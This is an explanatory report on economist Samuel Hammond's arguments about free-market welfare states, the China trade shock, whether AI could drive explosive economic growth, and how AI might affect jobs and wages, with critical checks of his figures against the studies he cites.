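# Samuel Hammond on the Economics of Transformative AI: Growth, Labor and Institutions

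## Who is Samuel Hammond, and what did he argue before he turned to AI?

Samuel Hammond is a Canadian economist and policy analyst in Washington who writes about how artificial intelligence will affect economies and governments. Much of his recent work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. He expects AI to transform the economy, doubts that it will make output grow by 30% a year for long, and thinks government will be under the most strain. Before turning to AI, he wrote about welfare policy, especially how a country can let markets destroy old jobs without its voters turning against markets.

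Hammond studied economics at Saint Mary's, Carleton and George Mason universities, according to *Samuel Hammond*, his staff page at the Foundation for American Innovation. He held a graduate fellowship at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason, and worked for the Canadian government on regional development. He covered technology policy at Mercatus, then moved to the Niskanen Center, a think tank. In *Sam Hammond on Welfare Reform and Social Insurance*, a 2018 Mercatus Center podcast interview, he described Niskanen as a refuge for libertarians who had strayed from orthodoxy. He said he had strayed by thinking that a welfare state could be efficient and good for markets. He became Niskanen's director of social policy and is now director of AI policy and chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation.

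Three terms will recur in this report. Creative destruction is the process by which new industries grow and destroy old ones. Social insurance means public programs that pool risks such as job loss, illness and old age. A second-best policy is the best one available when political or practical limits rule out the ideal. Hammond named his newsletter *Second Best*, and he had already used the idea in his writing on welfare. In *What Is the "Free Market Welfare State" For?*, Hammond (2017) granted that the incentives of voters and officials keep democracies from first-best outcomes. A libertarian's ideal might be free markets with tiny government, but if voters won't tolerate that for long, the realistic choice is between free markets with a lot of social spending and markets that are no longer free.

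### Why free markets might need a welfare state

Hammond (2018), in *The Free-Market Welfare State*, starts from the economist Joseph Schumpeter's 1942 prediction that capitalism's success would undermine it. Schumpeter expected the upheaval capitalism caused to inspire movements that restricted it. Hammond tries to explain why most rich democracies have so far escaped this.

Hammond reasoned that a growing economy closes firms and whole trades as it opens others. The people who lose out want security, and in a democracy they have the votes to get some. Government can use the gains from growth to support their incomes, or it can protect their jobs with tariffs, bailouts and licensing rules. Where income support is thin, voters push for protection because they have few alternatives. Protection then slows growth, which makes income support look even less affordable. He argued that universal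 insurance breaks this cycle because workers who can still pay the rent have less reason to fight to keep the old factory open.

Hammond treats taxing and spending as different from regulating, though both count as big government in American politics. A tax-funded pension, unlike rent control, doesn't forbid two people from making a particular bargain. He takes the distinction from the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek, who saw no conflict in principle between individual freedom and a state that helps organize insurance against sickness and accident.

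Hammond's best small example is occupational licensing, which spread as employment moved from unionized factories to services. He calls it "a kind of third- or fourth-best solution" for workers who wanted secure wages. Licensing raises prices for everyone else and makes it harder to change jobs after an economic shock. He thinks a general system of income security would have weakened demand for it.

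Hammond thinks the insurance has to be universal because narrow programs create narrow lobbies. When reformers wanted to add fruit and vegetables to a federal nutrition program for mothers and infants, the dairy industry fought them because it feared losing its share of the money. Canada's Conservatives instead combined several small programs into one cash allowance for children, which lasted because it benefited both parents who stayed at home and parents who went out to work.

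### The evidence from the China shock

Hammond's evidence comes from trade. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and he says its exports destroyed nearly two million American jobs in manufacturing and related services. His footnote cites Feenstra and Sasahara (2017), who estimated in *The ‘China Shock’, Exports and U.S. Employment* that 2.0 million jobs were lost between 1995 and 2011, 1.4 million of them in manufacturing. Their period begins six years before China joined, but Autor and co-authors estimated a similar loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million for 1999 to 2011 in *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag of the 2000s*. Hammond doesn't mention that Feenstra and Sasahara also found that growth in American goods exports to the whole world created demand for 3.7 million jobs. That is a net gain of 1.7 million after subtracting the jobs lost to Chinese imports, but a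 net loss after subtracting those lost to goods imports from all countries. The omission does little harm to his argument, because new jobs in export industries don't help a furniture worker who can't get one.

Hammond says that in the regions most exposed to Chinese imports, federal disability insurance was more than twice as responsive to the shock as unemployment insurance and Trade Adjustment Assistance combined. Trade Adjustment Assistance is the federal program meant for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition.

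The numbers come from Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), who compared 722 local labor markets between 1990 and 2007. For each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, yearly disability payments rose by $8.40 per resident, unemployment benefits by $3.42 and trade adjustment aid by $0.23. The rise in disability payments was 2.3 times the rise in the other two combined, so the claim holds in dollars. The order reverses in percentage terms, with trade adjustment aid growing by about 15%, unemployment benefits by 3.5% and disability payments by 2%. The dollar estimates for the two smaller programs are also too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Dollars are still the right unit for Hammond's purpose, because he wants to know where the money came from.

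Later work lowers the ratio slightly. In *How Are Workers Compensated Following Trade Liberalization?*, Kim and Pelc used workers' actual petitions to trace trade adjustment aid and found that it responded 1.7 to 3.3 times as much as Autor and colleagues had estimated. Even at the top of that range, disability insurance is about twice as responsive as the other two programs together. In *The Cost of Trade With China*, a 2019 essay for The Bulwark, Hammond put the ratio at more than 30. That looks like a mistake, because $8.40 is about 36 times the figure for trade adjustment aid alone.

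Whatever the exact ratio, the pattern is bad for workers, because most people who go on federal disability insurance stay on it for life, and its rules restrict them from working. The support was also small. Autor and colleagues found that the same $1,000 of imports cut annual wage and salary income by $549 per working-age adult, while government transfers of all kinds rose by $58 per resident. Hammond also cites studies linking exposure to Chinese imports with political polarization, the election of nativists to Congress and the presidential campaigns of Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump.

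Hammond's shakiest figure is his claim that, in the decade after 1999, automation and productivity growth eliminated nearly four times as many American factory jobs as Chinese trade did. His only footnote for the claim cites a paper about declining business dynamism, and other estimates don't fit the ratio well. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025) attributes about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 to China, so the ratio would be at most three to one even if automation caused all the other losses. It probably didn't, since Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, reviewed the research and found little evidence of a causal link to automation. ITIF's *Trade vs. Productivity* (2017) attributes more than two-thirds of the 5.7 million factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2010 to trade pressure and weak American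 competitiveness. A year after his paper, Hammond (2019), in *The China Shock Doctrine*, himself attributed 45% to 55% of the losses in the first years after 2000 to Chinese imports, which would mean automation could not have eliminated many more jobs than Chinese trade did.

This matters because Hammond uses the four-to-one ratio to extend his argument from trade to automation. The 2018 paper already names robotics and artificial intelligence as far bigger disruptions to come, and the ratio makes them sound like more of what the country had just lived through. Without it, he can still argue, as he did in The Bulwark, that a worker's need for security is the same whether trade, technology or a recession took the job. That seems right as a matter of fairness, but it is less clear that voters react the same way. The China shock was sudden and hit particular towns, which is why economists could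 measure its political effects at all, while automation has usually been slower and more spread out.

### The map of countries, and Denmark

Hammond's other main piece of evidence is a chart that places rich countries on two axes. The first measures how free a country's markets are. It uses the economic freedom index of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, but leaves out the three scores for government size, which would lower a country's rating for having a welfare state. Hammond takes the geometric mean of the remaining nine scores, three each for regulatory efficiency, openness and the rule of law. The second axis uses an OECD measure of the income that social programs guarantee, as a share of the country's median income. The chart plots each country by its distance from the OECD average on both axes.

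| | Low income transfers | High income transfers |
|---|---|---|
| **Freer markets** | Libertarian: United States | Free-market welfare state: Denmark, Ireland |
| **Less free markets** | Reactionary populist: Hungary, Greece | Social democratic: Slovenia |

On the map, American politics runs along one diagonal, from libertarians to social democrats. Countries mostly line up along the other, from Hungary and Greece up to Denmark, but the United States sits further into the libertarian corner than any other country. Hammond infers that the American position is unstable. He compares the countries' diagonal to a saddle path in economics, because a country can stray from it but political pressure pulls it back. The United States would then either build up its social insurance or slide toward protectionism with meager benefits. A later, shorter version in Symposium, *The Case for a Free-Market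 Welfare State*, keeps the map and the job figures but drops the design principles.

Hammond likes Denmark's system best. Danish employers can fire people easily, and collective agreements govern most of the labor market, with few statutes. In return, the state replaces much of workers' lost wages, upwards of 90% by the figure Hammond gave the Mercatus Center, and provides retraining and hiring subsidies for people still out of work after about three months. One Dane in five changes jobs every year. When falling demand forced the wind-turbine maker Vestas to lay off about a sixth of its workforce in 2012, it asked for a bailout and the energy minister refused. Hammond contrasts this with General Motors in 2008, whose $100 billion in unfunded pension obligations put Washington under heavy pressure to save the company. Danish retirees rely on a universal pension, so they lose less when a firm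 fails. Hammond does not think the United States can simply copy Denmark, whose system rests on a century-old bargain between labor and capital.

### What the insurance should look like

Hammond leaves detailed proposals for later and offers principles instead.

Hammond argues that benefits should come as cash where possible. A poor household may need to pay its phone bill more urgently than it needs groceries, yet selling more than $100 of food stamps is a felony. He also sees cash as support for people who take risks. He cites the economist Gareth Olds, who found that households newly eligible for food stamps after an expansion in the 2000s were 20% more likely to start a business, whether or not they claimed the benefit. This is consistent with the idea that people take more risks when they know they have a safety net.

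Hammond also argues that benefits should follow the person, not the employer. More than half of American workers get health insurance through their job, with the help of over $250 billion a year in tax subsidies, and many stay in jobs they would otherwise leave. Hammond prefers universal public coverage for catastrophic medical costs, an idea with a long history among free-market economists, including Milton Friedman.

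For workers already hit by a shock, he wants subsidized jobs for the long-term unemployed, help with job search and moving, and a British-style disability benefit that people keep if they go back to work.

Finally, he would tie working-age benefits to past employment and contributions, mainly because, he argues, voters resent immigrants less when those immigrants have paid into the system. This is in tension with his case for universality, since a contributory benefit excludes people who have never held a steady job, and AGI could make that group much larger.

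### The free-market objections

The Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, shares Hammond's view that regulation does more harm than spending, but its *Free market welfare* disputes his 2017 essay. Hammond had argued, following the philosopher Joseph Heath, that the welfare state is a kind of mutual insurance and belongs with public goods like national defense. The institute answered that social insurance is not a public good, because one person's unemployment check is money another person can't have, and a fund can easily exclude people who haven't paid. Nineteenth-century workers bought sickness, life and even unemployment cover through friendly societies, voluntary clubs that pooled their members' dues. The institute conceded that this left a lot of people without cover. It argued that markets can insure the majority and that the state should step in for the rest.

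The institute is right about the definition, but Hammond's case doesn't depend on the term, because it also rests on adverse selection. The people most eager to buy insurance are the ones most likely to claim, which drives up premiums until safer customers leave. *It (Still) Takes a Nation* (Hammond, 2019) takes up the history. Friendly societies traditionally charged everyone the same. Once commercial insurers learned to price risk in the nineteenth century, they could offer lower premiums, and the societies struggled to keep their members. In Oxfordshire, 29% of the societies with known dates failed within ten years of opening, and their number was falling from 1890, well before Britain passed its National Insurance Act in 1911.

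This is a good answer to nostalgia for friendly societies but a weaker one to the institute's broader point, since the societies lost out partly to private companies that sold insurance successfully. Hammond's argument is strongest on unemployment, where private cover has rarely existed outside trade unions.

*No Such Thing as a Free-Market Welfare State* (2018), published by the American free-market foundation FEE, objected to Hammond's 2018 paper by questioning whether the Nordic countries succeeded because of their welfare states or in spite of them. These countries are also small and fairly homogeneous, and the far-right Sweden Democrats were then polling above 20%. That polling is awkward for Hammond, who cites research on European elections to argue that universal welfare states hold down the reactionary vote. One country can't overturn a general tendency, and Sweden's markets stayed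 open, but a far-right party still gained substantial support in a country with generous social insurance.

### How much can the map prove?

The correlation between social insurance and open markets shows little about cause. Hammond's argument requires that insurance keeps markets open, but a plot of a few dozen countries at one moment would look the same if open markets led to more insurance. Hammond himself argued in The Bulwark that Europe's small open economies built large welfare states because exposure to world trade made their voters demand them. Both explanations could be true, but then the correlation doesn't show how much of it comes from insurance protecting trade, which is the part that matters for American policy.

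The market axis also has a problem, because a third of its scores measure the rule of law. Countries with honest courts and competent officials will do well on those scores, and they can probably also run a big benefits system without waste or theft. Good government could therefore produce much of the pattern by itself. Wealth could too, since richer countries tend to spend more on social programs.

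Sweden's history is evidence against the simple version of the argument, that social insurance keeps governments from intervening in markets. Sweden already had universal insurance when, in the 1970s, it turned to subsidies for failing industries, tighter labor rules and a brief attempt to socialize corporate profits. Hammond rightly uses the episode to show how much damage intervention does.

A better test would compare how places voted after the same economic shock but different amounts of help. Kim and Pelc's study partly does this. They found that where members of Congress disparaged trade adjustment aid, fewer workers applied for it and more seem to have ended up on disability insurance, but they didn't measure votes. The evidence that trade shocks contribute to populism is fairly good, but the claim that insurance would have prevented it rests mostly on inference.

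David Beckworth, who interviewed Hammond for the Mercatus Center, asked him why the arrangement should fail now when the United States had been an outlier for so long. Hammond replied that the country used to be such a large share of the world economy that foreign shocks hardly affected it, and that China had ended this. He added that some forty years of fairly stagnant technology had spared Americans the kind of disruption seen in the Industrial Revolution. If artificial intelligence and robotics ended that stagnation, he said, the upheaval would need a political outlet, and he worried about which one Americans would choose.

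## Will AI make the economy grow explosively?

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (November 2023), Hammond responds to two reports on whether AI could make world output grow by 30% a year. That is about ten times the historical rate, and would double the world economy every two to three years. Hammond expects an "intelligence explosion", a burst of rapid improvement in AI, and faster science as well. He mostly disputes how much of this would reach GDP.

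### The case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson made the historical case in his 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. For most of the last 10,000 years, more output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again, and growth sped up. In the late nineteenth century birth rates fell, and extra output stopped producing extra workers. Capital and technology couldn't keep growth accelerating by themselves, so growth in the rich economies steadied. AI that can do people's work would let extra output add workers again, because a company can buy more AI with its profits.

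Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments on both sides in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They concluded that if AI automates nearly all work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They count growth as explosive if world output rises 30% above its previous peak in even one year. Hammond only denies that growth could reach 30% "on a sustained basis", so they disagree less than their tone suggests.

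### Why so much depends on one exponent

Both reports rely on growth models that Hammond traces back to a standard equation:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is labor. A is total factor productivity (TFP), which covers technology, institutions and anything else that lets an economy get more from the same inputs. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital. If α is one third, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by 26%. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output, because in principle you could build and staff a second copy of every factory.

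Growth is normally limited because an economy can build more machines but not more people. If AI can replace labor (L), that limit goes away. AI workers become another kind of capital, the two exponents add up to 1, and the equation reduces to Y = A·K, which economists call the AK model. Doubling capital then doubles output, and if people keep reinvesting the same share of output, growth continues at a constant rate without any new technology.

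Hammond objects that this result depends on α being exactly 1. Without depreciation, capital grows at a rate proportional to K^(α−1), which is constant when α is 1. At α = 0.9, a thousandfold rise in capital halves the growth rate, and at α = 1.1 the same rise doubles it. When α is above 1, the rate keeps rising until the equation gives infinite output at a finite date, which economists call hyperbolic growth. The table shows what happens if capital initially grows at 30% a year, compounded continuously.

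| α | Growth rate after capital has risen a thousandfold | Years to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15% | 33 |
| 1.0 | 30% | 23 |
| 1.1 | 60% | 17 |

The knife edge matters much more in the limit than over the next few decades. Even at α = 0.9, capital growth takes 33 years to fall by half, and by then output is about 500 times higher. The eventual convergence of growth to zero would not matter to people living through that. It is harder to say whether growth could get anywhere near 30% in the first place.

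### How research lowers the threshold

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that α doesn't need to reach 1, because some of the new AI workers would do research and raise A. To estimate how much, they use *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which Hammond cites against them. Bloom and colleagues found that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

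Erdil and Besiroglu estimate from this that the return on research is about 0.32, so doubling research effort eventually raises A by about 25%. If research effort grows in step with capital, output rises with K to the power α + 0.32, and this exponent is more than 1 whenever α is above 0.68. When α is 0.68, doubling capital directly raises output by about 60%, and the extra research raises that by another 25%, so output doubles.

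Hammond reports the 0.68 correctly, though the paper calls the exponent β. Its condition for hyperbolic growth is λ/φ + β > 1, where λ measures how much extra research effort helps and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025) gives an equivalent condition and rounds the return on research to one third. Falling research productivity can't refute the 0.68 threshold by itself, because the threshold already accounts for it.

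Hammond recognizes this and replies that the 0.32 would itself fall toward zero without a major technological breakthrough, which would raise the threshold back to 1. However, Trammell and Korinek put natural resources at less than 5% of income. If resources are the only input that AI can't multiply, α is about 0.95, and any return on research above 0.05 is enough. The 0.32 would have to fall by more than four fifths to reach that level, and Hammond doesn't estimate how fast that would happen.

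His example is Qatar, where employers can hire as many migrants as they like and one more worker adds very little. But that happens when the number of workers grows faster than everything they work with, and in the AK model the number of machines grows too. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants with the same skills as the existing population, who leave wages unchanged once the country has built enough capital for them.

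### Do increasing returns add up?

Hammond also objects that increasing returns in one place don't necessarily produce increasing returns for the whole economy. New York becomes more productive when clever people move there, but the towns they leave become less productive, and eventually the city gets too crowded. A pizzeria might keep reinvesting its revenue in making pizza more efficiently until its customers tire of pizza and want hamburgers. Its ideas about pizza may not help much with hamburgers. Newer growth models reflect this by dividing research between improving existing products and inventing new ones, which weakens or removes the benefit of sheer scale.

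This is a good objection to relying on automated research alone. Trammell and Korinek find that at a return of one third, automating research but not production would not produce explosive growth. They also describe reasons it might barely raise long-run growth. Experiments may have to happen one after another, however many researchers there are. Faster innovation also gives an inventor less time to profit before someone else does better, so firms may invest less in innovation.

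This objection is weaker against the argument from automated production, which doesn't depend on increasing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu show this in a separate calculation that holds technology fixed, which Hammond doesn't address. They assume that software as efficient as a human brain would need about 10^15 calculations a second, which would cost around $15,000 in hardware and electricity per AI worker at the prices of the time. An economy that invests 20% of its output could then grow by more than 30% a year just by building more AI workers and more machines for them.

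The calculation also depends heavily on the price of an AI worker. If the brain performs ten times more calculations than assumed, which is within the range of serious estimates, the economy would have to invest all of its output. The $15,000 also doesn't include a body. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost around $100,000 each, and by their formula, giving one to every AI worker would raise the required investment rate to over 80%. Plenty of AI workers wouldn't need robots, and computing gets cheaper every few years. Still, these prices seem a better reason to doubt the argument than the knife edge.

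### Growth per person

Hammond relies on the neoclassical view that, in the long run, accumulating inputs can raise total output, but only better technology and institutions can keep raising output per person. This is mostly right for ordinary economies. Adding machines brings diminishing returns because the number of workers is limited, and adding workers also adds people who share the output.

This distinction doesn't hold for AI workers. They add to the workforce without adding to the population, so if they double output, output per person doubles too. Erdil and Besiroglu see "some kernel of truth" in the worry that using the extra output to make the same number of people better off may be harder than providing the same things for more people. But they answer that lifting everyone to the living standards of their country's richest residents would multiply GDP many times without any new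 inventions.

Hammond's own evidence arguably supports the case for explosive growth. He points out that migrants from poor countries close more than 40% of the wage gap with Americans as soon as they arrive, and he infers that Americans are rich mainly because of their technology and institutions. If he is right, a new AI worker in America would have those advantages from its first day.

He also argues, citing the economist Thomas Philippon, that TFP grows by adding a similar amount each year rather than by compounding. If TFP stands at 100 and rises by 2 every year, it grows by 2% now but by only 1% once it reaches 200. People keep getting richer while the growth rate falls toward zero. Philippon found that the size of the yearly increase rarely changes. In the United States it has changed once in 130 years, around 1930, after industry adopted electricity on a large scale. British data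 show earlier changes in the late seventeenth century and around 1830. Hammond expects AI to make the yearly increase larger.

In a pure AK economy, though, the growth rate depends on the level of A. If TFP growth is additive, A rises by equal steps and so does the growth rate. Hammond's argument is stronger when natural resources limit production. Trammell and Korinek show that long-run growth in that case equals the growth rate of technology divided by the resource share. With a 5% share, technology that improves by 1% a year supports output growth of 20% a year, compared with about 1.5% when capital's share is a third and labor is the bottleneck. But if technology improves additively, its growth rate falls below 1% over time, and output growth falls in proportion.

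### Institutions and wants

Hammond finds it hard to imagine current institutions surviving even a fraction of this pace. Erdil and Besiroglu had argued that 30% annual growth would only double the peak rate of China, which reached about 15% and sustained around 10%. Hammond replies that China started from a much lower base. A person can survive a car accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but 60 to 600 in the same time could kill them. He thinks growth that fast would mean overriding property rights and replacing much of the institutional order.

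That might be an accurate forecast of what explosive growth would do to a country, but it doesn't show that growth would stop. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation could hold AI back for decades, because the rewards for using it would be so large. They cite Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s until Britain gave up in the 1840s. This is decent evidence that technology crosses borders, but not of how fast a society can rebuild itself around a technology it already has. Hammond also weakens his own case by expecting regulators to lose much of their power to enforce rules, since that would remove some of the restraints on growth.

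Physical limits look further away. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world could use about a thousand times more energy and build on roughly a hundred times more land. If output could grow only in proportion to the land used, growth of 30% a year would reach the hundredfold limit in less than 18 years. Growth that lasted that long would count as explosive, though Hammond could still call it temporary.

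Apart from the demand for human work, which mainly affects wages, Hammond's remaining objection to explosive growth is that people can only want so much. A day has only 24 hours, so the comedian Jay Leno, for example, can't drive all the cars he owns. A planet made of diamond adds nothing to GDP if nobody values it, and if we ever reached one, diamonds would become as cheap as sand. If people could live in virtual worlds, they might have everything they wanted for the price of electricity, and measured output might even fall.

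I find this more convincing as an argument about welfare than about GDP.

Hammond concedes that competition for status could keep measured GDP rising long after growth had stopped making anyone happier. GDP also includes investment, so an economy could grow very fast by building data centers, factories and robots, even if consumers had little interest in buying more.

### What Hammond expects instead

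Hammond forecasts a large but temporary speed-up in economic growth. AI would spread through the economy in a series of S-shaped curves, each slow at first, then fast, then flat. Together they would raise growth, perhaps dramatically, but the faster the economy grew, the sooner it would reach its new limits.

He had put a number on this two months earlier in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a scenario in which American government barely adapts to AI. AI that is indistinguishable from people on most tasks becomes possible by 2029. By the late 2030s, new services have pushed GDP growth above 5% a year. General-purpose robots then start to raise physical production, though bottlenecks make the gains very uneven. Hammond offers this as informed speculation. Growth of 5% would be extraordinary for a rich country and would double the economy in about 14 years. Explosive growth of 30% is only six times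 that rate, though Hammond writes that his forecasts differ from those of the explosive-growth theorists "by orders of magnitude".

His account of the long run is inconsistent. He writes that incomes will keep rising while the growth rate "trends to zero", but also that the economy will settle at "a higher balanced growth rate". Balanced growth normally means a constant percentage, so these can't both be true. The most charitable reading is that he means larger yearly gains in income, which would still shrink as a percentage. But he also predicts an "absurdly high, but asymptotic, standard of living", and an asymptote is a ceiling, so the yearly gains would shrink too. These descriptions imply very different futures, though all of them rule out permanent 30% growth.

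### The evidence since 2023

So far, growth has not been unusual. American growth averaged 2.2% a year from 2000 to 2025, compared with 2.3% in Britain at its industrial peak, according to Rinehart's *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (2026). The comparison fits Hammond's position because it shows that an economy can remake a society without growing at anything like 30%. At the Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth still appears small. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

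Pethokoukis (2026) reports in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* that about 80% of the economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in a spring 2026 survey thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like 2026. But ordinary growth today is weak evidence against an explosion later. Trammell and Korinek point out that economic statistics would give little warning if the explosion began with AI automating its own research.

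That research has advanced much faster than GDP has grown, and the economy-wide return of about one third may not apply to it. Trammell and Korinek calculate a return of about 5 for semiconductors, assuming the industry doesn't benefit from ideas developed elsewhere, and report an estimate above 1 for AI software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two feedback loops, in which progress in one research field raises productivity in others and higher output pays for more research. They find that the two loops together can offset diminishing returns to ideas.

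Other work gives Hammond some support. Trammell and Korinek note that automated researchers may need information that only comes from real economic activity, in which case research can't run far ahead of the economy. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth toward infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, because the time for each round of self-improvement must shrink rapidly toward zero. This is evidence against the most extreme growth curves, but growth can still be faster than exponential without heading toward infinity at a finite date.

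Hammond has since made a much stronger claim about AI research in a paper he co-wrote for a University of Cambridge program on AI science and policy. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) argues that automating this research could compress years of AI progress into months, even allowing for diminishing returns and for tasks that are hard to automate. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The paper cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The other contributors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*.

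Hammond's view of AI research seems to have changed. He already expected an intelligence explosion in 2023, but in his scenario that year, shortages of data and computing power prevented a sudden takeoff, and in his essay the return on research fell toward zero. His view of GDP shows no similar sign of change. AI could improve very quickly in the laboratory while factories, hospitals and permit offices took years to catch up. But if research returns hold up better than he assumed in 2023, his case against explosive growth has to rest mostly on those slower parts of the economy.

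## What will happen to jobs and wages?

Hammond doubts that AI will cause permanent mass unemployment, because somebody has to buy what the machines make. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth*, he starts from the accounting rule that one person's spending is another person's income, so whatever an economy produces and sells becomes income for someone. When AI makes some things cheap, people have more money left to spend on things that still require human work, and that spending pays wages. In *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, a 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said society would collapse under true technological unemployment, since nobody could pay for what it produced.

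History mostly supports his view. Tawil (2026) notes in *The AI Labor Debate* that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that didn't exist in 1940. But people had to fill those jobs because no machine could, whereas AGI might be able to fill new ones.

### The Baumol effect

Hammond relies on the economist William Baumol's explanation, from the 1960s, of why some services keep getting more expensive. When the rest of the economy becomes more productive, services that don't become more productive get relatively more expensive. For example, televisions have become cheap while child care takes more of a family's budget.

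Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and people always want one unit of care for every unit of goods. A worker can produce one unit of either in a day, so 50 people make 50 units of goods and 50 provide 50 units of care. Then new tools let each goods worker make ten units a day. If nobody changed jobs, there would be 500 units of goods but only 50 of care, so workers move into care. About 9 people now make 91 units of goods, and the other 91 provide 91 units of care. Output of both has risen by about 82%, and so has everyone's pay, including that of carers who provide no more care per day than before. Care now costs ten times as much relative to goods.

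Even if goods became free, output could at most double, because 100 workers can't provide more than 100 units of care. This is why Hammond thinks the Baumol effect limits growth as well as protecting jobs. He quotes the economist Charles Jones, who writes that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Hammond's one quibble is with the word "essential". When he wrote, the average Starbucks barista in Washington earned $17.47 an hour plus tips and benefits, while the average wage in India was $2 to $3. Nobody strictly needs a barista, since machines can already pour coffee, but Hammond argues that Washington's high incomes let people pay for a human to do it. He concludes that the Baumol effect has less to do with tasks machines can't perform than with people having to spend their income on something.

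But the barista earns so much only partly because her customers are rich. Starbucks also has to pay enough to keep her from taking another job in Washington, where other employers can pay well because their workers are productive. If AI did those other jobs, the customers might be just as rich, but many more people would compete to pour their coffee. Qatar, an example Hammond uses in the same essay, has plenty of rich customers but treats its migrant workers poorly.

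### When AI can do the care too

If the 100-worker economy gains machines that do either job exactly as well as a person, customers no longer need people for care. A machine's owner can charge the same as a person for the same work.

| Who does the work | Units of goods and of care | People's share of income | Daily pay per person (units of each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, old tools | 50 | 100% | 0.5 |
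| 100 people, better tools for goods | 91 | 100% | 0.91 |
| 100 people and 900 machines | 909 | 10% | 0.91 |
| 100 people and 9,900 machines | 9,091 | 1% | 0.91 |

In the last two rows, everyone can still find work and nobody's pay has fallen, but pay has stopped rising and almost all the income goes to whoever owns the machines. Hammond's accounting rule still holds, because the owners' profits are income too. But he treats income and wages as nearly the same thing when he writes that production must "ultimately translate into incomes and thus human labor demand". A retired couple, for example, can live on dividends and consume plenty without working or hiring anyone.

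Erdil and Besiroglu argued that labor's share of income collapses if AI workers can replace people directly. Hammond says this makes "superficial sense", but replies that lumber adds nothing to GDP if no one is there to buy it. If owners spent all their income building more machines, he expects that production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, as happened with China's ghost cities.

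Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, takes up the same worry in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* He asks whether output could shrink if wages collapsed and firms stopped investing because they expected weak demand. He pictures an island where 100 workers and 10 capital owners live on fish and coconuts. If machines took over the harvest, the workers would have no wages to buy it with, and the 10 owners could eat only a limited amount. The lack of demand would be a real problem, but it wouldn't guarantee anyone a job, because a government could address it by sending people money. Hammond himself writes that governments and central banks can correct a shortfall in demand.

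Hammond also relies on human wants being both unlimited and limited. In the interview he said new jobs appear because human wants are infinite, but in the essay he calls this a fiction and uses the limits on wants to argue against explosive growth. If wants are limited, some of the gains from AI would go into leisure. Hammond accepts this, and said that with AGI people might earn $100,000 a year by working a few hours a day. At three hours a day and 250 days a year, that is about $133 an hour, so this much leisure depends on human labor remaining very valuable.

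Hammond has a better reason to expect some work to stay human: people often care who made or did something. A perfect copy of the *Mona Lisa* wouldn't fetch the price of the original. Computers have beaten the best human chess players for years, yet chess is more popular than ever because people like watching other people compete. His interviewer, Gus Docker, objected that AI could invent a charismatic chess player and pass it off as human. Hammond couldn't rule that out, but said that whoever made money from the fake would spend it and create jobs somewhere. This again assumes that the spending would go to people.

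Even a strong preference for humans may not support many households. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* raises the possibility that labor keeps a noticeable share of income only because of a few top entertainers. Chess already has this problem, since millions play and very few make a living at it.

### Why computing power could cap wages

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what happens to wages when AI can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He calls work "bottleneck" work if the economy needs more of it to keep growing, such as producing energy or food. All other work is "supplementary", which might include hospitality and the arts.

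Restrepo shows that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If people alone did one of these jobs, the fixed number of workers would hold back an economy whose computing power was growing, so automating that job would be worthwhile. From then on, a worker is worth the computing power she saves. If it takes $40 of computing to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $40 an hour. Her wage doesn't fall to zero, because the computing power has other valuable uses.

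People can keep doing supplementary work, but only for less than the cost of the computing power that would replace them, since otherwise employers would automate it. So Hammond's barista might well keep her job, but her pay would no longer rise with the economy. Total wages level off while output keeps growing, so labor's share of income tends to zero.

Restrepo also finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy can't pay them less than that in total. Individual workers can still lose income. If the speed of automation depends on progress in software, someone whose skill machines can't yet copy may earn a large premium that vanishes as soon as machines can copy it. The adjustment is more gradual if automation is limited by a shortage of computing power.

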